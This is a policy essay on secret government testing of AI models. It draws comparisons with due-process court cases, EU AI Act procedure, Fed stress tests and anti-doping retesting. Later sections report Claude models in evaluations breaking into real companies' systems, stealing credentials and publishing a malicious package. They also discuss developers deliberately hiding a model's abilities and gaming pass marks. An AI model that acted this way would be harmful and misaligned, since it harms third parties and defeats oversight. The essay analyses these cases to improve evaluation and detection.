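The administration has given several reasons for secrecy. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the administration argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. The October letter said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the names of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists companies had given the government.

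The last is a good reason to withhold some of the emails, since a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest business rivals and foreign intelligence services. It does not explain why the government has to withhold all seven pages of the framework, since it could publish a few sentences about how it selects partners without naming any of them.

The administration's strongest argument for secrecy is that publishing the benchmark's hacking tasks could help attackers. Critics largely accept this. Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, says that targeted restrictions could protect such details without hiding the whole process.

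Londoño's main objection is that secrecy undermines the purpose of an outside evaluation, which is to build trust. The public can't tell whether a model passed or failed because of its safety or because of its maker's political standing. His demand that the government publish its definition of a covered model partly conflicts with the order, because the classified process sets the threshold for coverage. The government could publish the kind of ability it measures and the consequences of being covered, and still keep the technical threshold secret.

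The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House to ask for the framework. Tim Harper of the center told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. This objection would remain even if every test had to stay secret, because the government could explain its legal authority without revealing any hacking tasks. CBS News also reported that neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or disclose that it took place.

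The Semafor columnist who partly defends the secrecy thinks critics have misunderstood it. He says the government isn't hiding a good test of whether models are safe, because nobody has one yet. He compares AI today with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and accidents to make safe. The comparison is a reason to expect less of the framework, but it is a weak reason to keep the framework secret. If the science is young, the government has more to gain from outside criticism. Aviation became safer partly because investigators published what they learned from crashes.

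The White House has been more open about a different programme. Under a voluntary accord signed in September, six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) takes these dates from a White House statement. A government can evidently publish a voluntary programme's members, requirements and deadlines without revealing any test.

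### What US courts have said about secret scoring

A company can learn what to do from a published standard, but if it follows the standard and still gets the wrong score, it needs a way to contest the result. US courts have dealt with secret scoring mainly under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires fair procedures before the government takes away someone's liberty or property.

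Houston's school district rated teachers with software that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test results. A private company, SAS, owned the software and treated its workings as a trade secret. Teachers could lose their jobs partly because of a low score, and neither they nor the district could recalculate it. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with more access than an ordinary teacher had.

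In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial, reasoning that they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The trade secrets of SAS, the company that calculated the scores, did not excuse the district. He said the remedy in such a case would be to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

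The same judge rejected the teachers' claim that the system was too irrational to be constitutional, because he thought a loose connection between the scores and better teaching was enough. So a government may be able to use a mediocre test, but may face legal trouble if nobody affected can check the marking. The ruling only sent the case to trial and does not bind other courts, but it suggests that the agency in the earlier example, which marked seven answers wrongly, would face more legal risk from hiding the answers than from writing ordinary questions.

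In the Idaho case, disclosure revealed problems with the data behind a secret formula. The state used the formula to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some people's budgets fell sharply. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, whose Idaho branch represented them, the state at first refused to explain the formula because it was a trade secret. When the lawyers obtained it, they learned that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because of errors and missing information, and built the formula from the rest.

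In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge ruled that the budget tool was unreliable enough to violate due process, and that people lacked an adequate way to challenge its results. Unlike the Houston judge, he reached a final decision on these points. He did not say that every government formula must be public, but the plaintiffs could hardly have proved the formula unreliable while the state kept it secret.

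These arguments don't transfer directly to AI developers. Courts recognise a teacher's contract and a person's entitlement to Medicaid as property interests. A company's interest in releasing a model on its preferred date may count for less, especially under a voluntary framework. National security is also a much stronger reason for secrecy than protecting a software company's trade secrets.

*Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) gives a better idea of how a court might treat security evidence. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that due process entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond, but the court did not require the government to hand over classified evidence. If a court applied the same rule to a restriction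 on an AI model, the government could keep the hacking tasks secret but might have to disclose other reasons for its decision. How much it had to disclose would then depend on what it treated as secret, and it appears to have changed its position on that in the dispute over the framework.

A more recent ruling involved an AI company, though not a test score. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled on the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain security risk. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that she found the government had denied the company the notice that due process requires, and that the label was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The case suggests that courts will sometimes question a claim of national security, but the evidence of retaliation was unusually strong.

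### What a developer can dispute in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets out more of the steps in advance. Its rules on models with "systemic risk", meaning risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market, begin with a public definition. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the EU's public criteria with the classified American benchmark.

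A provider (the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market) can calculate for itself whether its model is over the limit. If it is, the provider can still argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. If the European Commission disagrees, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The Commission can evaluate a model under Article 92 if the provider's documents don't settle whether it complies with the Act, or if the Commission needs to investigate systemic risks. It may request access through an API or other means, including source code. The request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, a deadline, and the fines for refusing.

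The provider also gets a chance to respond before the Commission acts on the result. The Act gives providers the procedural rights in an older EU product safety law. Under that law, an authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and must normally give the company at least ten working days to comment first, unless the matter is urgent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the provider can challenge them in the EU's Court of Justice.

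The Act does not say that a provider may see the test items. Suppose the Commission evaluates the model from the earlier example, and seven of the 126 answers it marked correct are wrong. The Commission has to tell the provider that the decision rests on a score of 63%. The provider can object, but to prove the error it would have to know which seven answers to challenge. EU law gives people a general right to see their own file, subject to legitimate interests in confidentiality, and the Commission could argue that keeping the items secret is such an interest.

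One way round this comes from EU competition cases, where the Commission sometimes lets a company's outside lawyers and economists read confidential documents that the company itself may not see. An AI provider could similarly choose an outside computer security specialist to check the marking and report only whether the score was right. The specialist would have to be someone the provider trusted, since a reviewer picked by the Commission would be checking the Commission's own work.

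### Bank stress tests

The closest regulatory experiment is the US Federal Reserve's annual test of whether large banks could survive a severe recession. The Fed invents a scenario with falling house prices and rising unemployment, then uses its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose. Banks with larger projected falls in capital generally have to hold more of it. A mistake in the models can therefore reduce a bank's lending by billions of dollars, or leave it without enough capital in a real crisis.

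For years, the Fed published the scenarios and results but not the full models. In 2019, it explained that banks with the complete models could change their businesses to improve their results without reducing their risks. Banks might also crowd into the assets that fared best under the models, which would make them more likely to fail together. And they might copy the Fed's models instead of assessing risk for themselves.

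Suppose a Fed model projects losses of 4% on loans to people with credit scores below 680 and 2% on loans to everyone else. A bank with $10 billion in loans to people who score 678 could swap them for loans to people who score 681. Its projected losses would fall from $400 million to $200 million, although the two groups are almost equally likely to repay.

The Fed adopted a compromise in 2019. It described its models in more detail and published the losses they would project for certain made-up loan portfolios. Like worked examples from a secret exam, these projections showed banks roughly how the models behaved without revealing every equation.

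In December 2024, banking and business groups sued the Fed over its stress tests. They argued that models which determine how much capital a bank must hold are rules, so the law required the Fed to publish them and invite comments. Banks also complained that their capital requirements changed unpredictably from year to year. The legal argument is close to Fuller's, and it is stronger against the stress tests than against the AI framework because the stress tests are compulsory.

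In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish the models in full and to take public comments on the models and the scenarios. Michael Barr, a member of its board and formerly its head of bank supervision, voted against the proposal. He warned that it would weaken the test and help banks game it. The majority thought that public criticism would improve the models and that banks deserved to know how the Fed set their requirements.

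The proposal kept one protection against gaming. The test uses a snapshot of each bank's loans and investments, and the Fed proposed moving the snapshot date from 31 December to 30 September, before it releases the next year's scenarios for comment. A bank would then know the models but would have to choose its portfolio before seeing the recession scenario. This is like an agency publishing its list of 50 areas of concern and drawing five of them after the developer has submitted its model.

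In February 2026, the Fed decided to keep banks' existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027 so that it could consider the comments on its models before using new results to set them. The 2026 test is therefore weak evidence for or against Barr's warning, because banks had little to gain that year from adjusting their portfolios to the published models.

Once the results count again, gaming should be detectable. Banks give the Fed detailed loan data, so supervisors could see whether loans start to cluster just on the favourable side of a threshold in a model. An agency that published its pass mark for AI models could watch for the same pattern. If a surprising number of models scored 58% or 59% against a limit of 60%, it could retest them on new questions in a different format.

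## Anti-doping: undisclosed detection methods and stored samples

Sports authorities publish the list of drugs they ban, but they don't always reveal how or when they test for them. They also store athletes' samples for years so scientists can retest them with methods that did not exist when the athletes competed. AI evaluators could copy both practices.

### What athletes can look up

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the rules that most international sports follow. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) requires the agency to publish a list of banned substances and methods at least once a year. Governments and sports bodies can comment on the draft, and changes normally take effect three months after publication. The penalties and laboratory procedures are also public. The new edition takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, a law firm's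 guide, describes it as a gradual development of the old rules rather than a radical change.

WADA publishes a "decision limit" for several banned substances that occur naturally in the body. A laboratory has to report a positive result when a sample exceeds this limit.

WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2026) forbids laboratory staff to tell athletes anything about a test method that could help them avoid detection, or to advise them on detection windows, meaning how long after a dose a test can still find the drug. The timing of tests is also secret. The International Olympic Committee, or IOC (2017), does not reveal its plan for distributing tests, because unpredictable testing is a better deterrent. Testers can demand a sample at any time and place, although between 11 pm and 6 am they should normally have a serious and specific suspicion of doping.

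The three-month notice period applies to the Prohibited List. The Code's article on detection methods covers their validity and sets no notice period, so a laboratory can use a new method before athletes have heard of it.

This secrecy is usually temporary. The laboratory standard allows scientists to publish their research, and they publish much of it. The *Annual Banned‐Substance Review 18th Edition*, for example, describes a more sensitive way to detect the steroid stanozolol, at between 0.1 and 0.25 billionths of a gram per millilitre of urine. An athlete who reads this still has to clear the drug from their body before a tester arrives.

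The system therefore closely resembles Dan-Cohen's split between a public rule of conduct and a private rule of decision. Athletes need to know that steroids are banned, but not which machine the laboratory will use to detect them.

### THG in 2003

In June 2003, an athletics coach anonymously sent a used syringe to the US Anti-Doping Agency. Don Catlin's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that it contained tetrahydrogestrinone, or THG, a steroid that no anti-doping laboratory had known about. A chemist had designed it to escape detection, and BALCO, a Californian food supplement company, gave it to athletes. The usual steroid test treated urine chemically before analysis, which broke down the THG. Catlin's team built a test that left THG intact.

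The agency said nothing publicly until October, while laboratories tested samples for THG. Several American athletes tested positive, as did the British sprinter Dwain Chambers, who had given his sample in Germany on 1 August. He received a two-year ban.

Keeping the discovery secret mattered for samples collected after the syringe arrived, such as Chambers's. If the agency had announced the discovery in June, athletes could have stopped taking THG before their next test. Secrecy made no difference to samples collected earlier, since the THG was already in the bottles. The investigation also depended on a tip-off, because it is hard to test for an unknown drug.

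THG was not on the banned list by name, but the rules also covered substances related to the listed steroids, and a disciplinary panel rejected Chambers's argument that THG was unrelated. The Code still lets WADA ban whole categories. An AI agency could similarly prohibit "substantial help to a beginner making a chemical weapon" without listing every way a model could provide it. Chemists can compare the structures of two molecules, but there is no equally precise way to decide whether a new AI ability is related to a listed one.

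### CERA at the 2008 Tour de France

CERA is a long-acting version of EPO, a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells. Before CERA went on sale in Europe in 2007 as a treatment for anaemia, its manufacturer, Roche, had worked with WADA on detecting it. Some cyclists still believed that no test could find it.

Riccardo Riccò won two stages of the 2008 Tour before the French authorities announced that his urine contained CERA. Little CERA passes into urine because the molecule is large, so laboratories also developed a blood test. The French agency used this test on stored blood after the race and caught Leonardo Piepoli, Stefan Schumacher and Bernhard Kohl, who had finished third. The IOC then had samples from that summer's Beijing Olympics tested for CERA and sanctioned five athletes, including the 1,500 metres champion Rashid Ramzi, the cycling road race silver medallist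 Davide Rebellin, and Schumacher again.

A surprise like this works only once against each method of cheating. By the next season, cyclists knew that laboratories could find CERA. Secrecy also has to end when the authorities bring a case, because the athlete is entitled to the laboratory's records in order to contest the result.

An AI agency could also keep a test method secret. Suppose a developer has scrambled its model's activations on hazardous text so that the model fails ordinary biology tests. The agency could develop a quick way to restore the model's knowledge and use it without warning. If the developer didn't know about the method, it could not have trained the model to resist it.

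The agency would need a copy of the weights to do this unobserved. Unlike an athlete, who never sees the urine analysis, a developer can watch every step of a test run through its own API. If the agency restricted the model because of the result, it would have to explain the new method to the developer, as a laboratory does.

### Keeping samples for ten years

Testers divide an athlete's urine between two sealed bottles, A and B. The laboratory opens the A bottle first, and if the result is positive, the athlete can ask for an analysis of the B bottle. The Code also allows a laboratory to split a single bottle, using one part for the first analysis and the other to confirm the result. This is useful when a stored sample has only one usable bottle left.

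If a sample tests negative, the organisation that ordered the test or WADA can have it analysed again at any time, but there is a deadline for bringing cases. The deadline was eight years for the London 2012 samples and is ten years for samples collected since 2015, according to *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) by the International Testing Agency (ITA), which runs the Olympic anti-doping programme. The ITA is storing every sample from the Milano Cortina Winter Games for up to ten years (ITA, 2026).

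Each bottle holds only a little urine, and every analysis uses some of it. In 2017, the IOC preferred to save most of its samples until near the deadline, in case scientists invented better tests. But while it waits, athletes who doped can keep competing. For the 2016 Rio Games, the ITA (2023) planned to start with samples from athletes who were still active and finish those before the 2024 Paris Games.

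Retesting also raises a question of fairness. Laboratories may use a better method on an old sample, but if WADA lowers a decision limit, the laboratory standard bars them from applying the new limit to samples collected before it took effect. If WADA raises a limit, laboratories apply it straight away because that benefits the athlete. In the London programme, the ITA looked for substances that were banned in 2012.

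### The results from Beijing and London

| Games | Tests at the time | Samples chosen for re-analysis | Cases or violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 4,800 | 1,053 | 65 |
| London 2012 | 5,000 | 2,727 | 73 |

The IOC's Beijing figures date from November 2017, and the 65 cases include the five from 2009. Athletes lost 31 medals because of the London violations.

Most of the London cases came from a single advance in detection. Laboratories test urine for metabolites, the compounds that steroids break down into in the body. Scientists discovered metabolites that stay in the body much longer than the ones laboratories had looked for in 2012. *Doping practices in international weightlifting* reports that this doubled the detection window for some steroids. Weightlifters had stopped taking steroids early enough for the known metabolites to disappear before the Games, so the original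 tests missed them. Retesting exposed 61 violations in weightlifting at the two Games, 34 of them by medallists. Two steroids, stanozolol and dehydrochloromethyltestosterone, made up 83% of the substances found.

The authorities chose samples from sports and countries where they suspected doping, so these figures don't estimate how many athletes were doping. By November 2017, the IOC had selected 584 London samples for its general programme and handled 44 cases from them. Those samples were about a fifth of the eventual total but produced well over half the cases.

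Retesting found far fewer cases from the Rio Games. AP's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests* (2026) counted ten by January 2026, and the ITA (2026) announced another positive in March. One likely reason is that the laboratory in Rio already had the improved steroid test, according to Dopinglist's *Re-analysis program for the Olympic Games Rio 2016 is launched*, so the first tests missed less that retesting could find. The authorities may also have retested fewer samples, or fewer athletes may have been doping.

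More sensitive tests can also catch people who did nothing wrong. *Further Insights Into the Metabolism of LGD‐4033 in Human Urine* describes disputes over samples that contained only a long-lasting metabolite, which might be the last trace of deliberate doping or might come from a contaminated supplement or contact with another person. Evidence of contamination in AI can be just as ambiguous, since traces of a test in a model's predictions don't show that contamination raised its score.

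### How an athlete can challenge a test

An athlete can't challenge WADA's decision to put a substance on the Prohibited List. They can challenge the detection method or the laboratory's work, but the Code makes it much harder to challenge the method.

Hearing panels presume that a method or decision limit is scientifically valid if WADA approved it after consulting scientists in the field, or if it has been peer reviewed. An athlete who wants to challenge this presumption must first notify WADA, which can then join the case. The athlete must show that the method or limit is more likely than not invalid. WADA thus both approves the methods and defends them in court, which raises concerns about a conflict of interest.

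Panels also presume that an accredited laboratory followed the rules. To rebut this, the athlete has to prove a departure from the laboratory standard, but only needs to show that it "could reasonably have caused" the positive result. The anti-doping organisation must then prove that the departure did not cause it.

That rule would suit secret AI tests well. In the earlier example, a model answers 126 of 200 hidden questions correctly, six more than the 60% limit. Suppose the published procedure forbids internet access, but the developer's logs show that the model had it for 20 of the questions. The developer can't prove that this changed the result, because it doesn't have the answer key. But that access could easily account for the six extra correct answers, so the agency would have to show that the result still held, for example by testing the model again on 20 equivalent questions.

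### The Veerpalu ruling

Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian skier and double Olympic champion, tested positive for human growth hormone in 2011. Everyone's body makes growth hormone, so finding it in a sample doesn't prove doping. The natural hormone is a mixture of several forms, while the manufactured drug contains only one. The test measured the ratio of that form to the others, and Veerpalu's ratio was above WADA's limit.

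The Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared him in March 2013. The judges accepted that the test was sound and said there were signs that he had taken the hormone, but they were not satisfied that WADA had set the limit correctly. They criticised the size of the samples behind it, the exclusion of some data, and the information about the statistical models.

The statistics were difficult because WADA wanted at most one clean athlete in 10,000 to exceed the limit. Suppose scientists test *n* clean athletes and none of them does. They can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

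3/n

To get this down to 1 in 10,000, they would have to test 30,000 clean athletes. WADA had far fewer, so its scientists fitted a curve to the results they had and extended it to the extreme values. Two curves that fit the ordinary results equally well can give quite different limits at the extreme.

After the ruling, WADA issued revised limits for growth hormone. It also changed the Code to presume, from 2015, that decision limits as well as methods are valid, so a similar challenge would now be harder to win.

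An AI agency could lose a case in the same way. Suppose it restricts any model that scores 60% on a virology test, because the 40 virologists who took the test all scored above that. A developer could accept the questions and the marking but still argue that 40 people are too few to show what a score of 60% means. For that, it would need to see the virologists' scores and know how the agency recruited them, but it wouldn't need the questions.

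### What went wrong in Moscow

Stored samples are useful only if nobody tampers with them. Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, had more than 1,400 samples destroyed in December 2014, shortly before WADA inspectors arrived. After he left for the United States, he described how laboratory staff at that year's Winter Olympics in Sochi had passed sealed sample bottles through a hole in the wall at night. Russian security officers had opened the bottles, and someone had replaced the urine with clean urine that the athletes had supplied months earlier. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, investigated for WADA and confirmed the main parts of Rodchenkov's account.

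WADA received a copy of the laboratory's database from a whistleblower in 2017 and an official copy from the laboratory in 2019. By comparing them, investigators found that someone had deleted or altered evidence of positive tests before the laboratory handed over the official copy.

Sealed bottles and international accreditation did not stop the Russian government, which controlled the laboratory building, from tampering. WADA could expose the altered data because it had a second copy that the Russian authorities had not touched. It now has the right to take samples and data from any laboratory, with or without notice.

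AI developers usually hold the only complete records of their own tests. A copy held elsewhere would make tampering much easier to detect. If the transcripts were too sensitive to share, the developer could publish their hashes on the day of the test, and an investigator could later check that nobody had changed the transcripts.

### Anthropic's review of past test runs

AI companies have begun to re-examine old tests. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its records for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this review of 141,006 past runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

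The models were trying to find flags on simulated networks built by Irregular, a company that designs security tests. Their instructions told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration meant that they did. The six runs made up three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the fictional target shared a name with its website. It obtained passwords and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
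- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. About 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the site removed it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter one company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing its account. Neither had noticed the intrusion, and they might never have found out without the stored transcripts.

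A small spot check would probably have missed all of this. If Anthropic had picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)^6 = 4%

Even with 10,000 runs, it would have been only 36%. Software can search a complete archive for signs of internet access much faster than people can read it, so there is little reason to keep only a sample.

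The Olympic retests of the London samples needed a test that nobody had in 2012, whereas the evidence of Anthropic's earliest incident, in April, was readable from the day it happened. The company began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The delay of about three months arose because the company had not looked earlier, and Anthropic says that monitoring the logs as the tests ran would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

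Anthropic also reviewed its own conduct, with help from Irregular, which had built the faulty tests. To its credit, Anthropic chose to publish embarrassing findings, but outsiders could not check the count of six at the time. Anthropic said it was discussing with METR an independent review that would include access to all the transcripts.

### What evaluators would need to keep

An evaluator can use transcripts to answer new questions only about what the model did and wrote in the original test. Transcripts don't show what the model would have done with better tools, or anything it detected but did not write. The evaluator needs the model's weights to investigate either.

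Testing doesn't use up a model's weights as it does a urine sample. An evaluator can copy the weights exactly and run the copy as often as it likes, so it has no reason to wait until near a deadline to test a stored model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

The weights alone are not enough to repeat a test. A columnist for SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, wants evaluators to keep a dated record of every run, including the test software version, network settings, targets, and active safeguards. The columnist warns that without such records, the logs may already have expired when a fault is found. Good records let an evaluator quickly work out which other tests a fault affected. For example, OpenAI had also disclosed that a model attacked a real website during one of Irregular's tests, and Irregular traced its customers' disclosures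 to the same problem in a single test scenario.

Suppose an agency stores every model it tests. In 2026, it clears a model that scores 35% on a hacking test, below the limit of 60%. Two years later, with much better supporting software, the same model scores 68% on equivalent questions. GPT-4 Turbo's gain from better software shows that a jump this large is realistic.

The agency could use the new result to require stronger safeguards if the model is still on sale. It should not necessarily punish the developer. An athlete who took stanozolol in 2012 broke a rule that existed in 2012, whether or not a laboratory could detect the drug then, but the developer may have tested its model with the best methods available and released it in good faith. A penalty would make more sense if the agency found that the developer had hidden the ability on purpose.

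The agency would also learn how far to trust its own tests. If it retested 40 models it had cleared and 12 exceeded the limit, it would know its original method had badly underestimated what models could do. It could then lower the limit for new models, or wait for more evidence before clearing them.

### Medals and released models

Even in sport, retesting often comes too late, because the IOC can't rerun a race after taking back a medal. AP reports that the Bulgarian sprinter Ivet Lalova, whose Rio sample tested positive in 2026, had reached the 200 metres final in 2016. Ella Nelson of Australia missed that final by one place, and the 200 metres was the only Olympic event of her career. Some cases take even longer, such as that of Soslan Daurov, a Belarusian wrestler at the Rio Games, against whom the ITA announced a ruling in October 2026.

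A hazard missed in an AI model could do far more damage than the loss of an athlete's place in a final. A developer that sells access through an API can withdraw the model or add safeguards, which protects people from then on. If it has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies users already have. No developer can undo an attack that has already happened. Retesting stored models is therefore a poor substitute for careful testing before release, particularly for open models.

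The threat of later detection may still deter a developer from cheating, as it is meant to deter athletes. Suppose a first test has a 10% chance of detecting a hidden ability, and a later retest has a 40% chance of detecting it if the first test missed it. The overall chance of detection is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 46%. But a company might accept that risk if it expected to earn billions before the retest and pay only a small fine afterwards. A penalty linked to the model's revenue would be a stronger deterrent.

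### The danger of keeping the weights

Athletes' stored urine samples are worth little to a thief, but someone who copied an archive of leading AI models could use or sell all of them and switch off their safeguards. Putting every company's models in one government building would therefore create an extremely attractive target.

It would be safer for each developer to keep its own models and give the agency only a hash of each. If the agency later wanted to retest a model, the developer would have to supply a file that matched the hash, perhaps inside an enclave. This would prevent a developer from substituting a weaker model, but not from deleting the original. Under the Code, an athlete who refuses to give a sample without a compelling reason commits a violation, even if nobody can show that they took a drug. The agency could likewise treat a missing model as a breach, with an exception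 for accidents.

The archive could also have a time limit. A model that is far ahead of its rivals today may be no better than free ones in a few years. Stealing it would then matter less, but retesting it would usually matter less too, unless people were still using it.

### Steroids, growth hormone and hacking skills

Stanozolol should not be in an athlete's urine, so a laboratory that finds it does not have to decide how much is normal, though it may have to ask how the drug got in. "Dangerous capability" has no such clear boundary. Every good programming model contains some knowledge of how to break into computers, and the same knowledge helps people defend them. Whether that knowledge is dangerous depends on who uses the model, what tools they have and what they could do without the model.

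Hacking skill is more like growth hormone because some amount is normal. Testers have to set a limit, and the hard part is justifying it. WADA could measure clean athletes to learn what was normal, and it still failed to justify its limit in the Veerpalu case. An AI agency has no group of models that it knows to be safe. It could compare a model with human experts or older models, but it would have to argue that a model scoring above them is dangerous.

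This also limits what a better test can do for AI. The test for long-lasting metabolites settled cases because everyone agreed that the steroid was banned, so the only possible dispute was whether an athlete had taken it. A more powerful hacking test would measure a stored model's hacking ability more accurately, but developers and regulators could still disagree about how much ability is too much.
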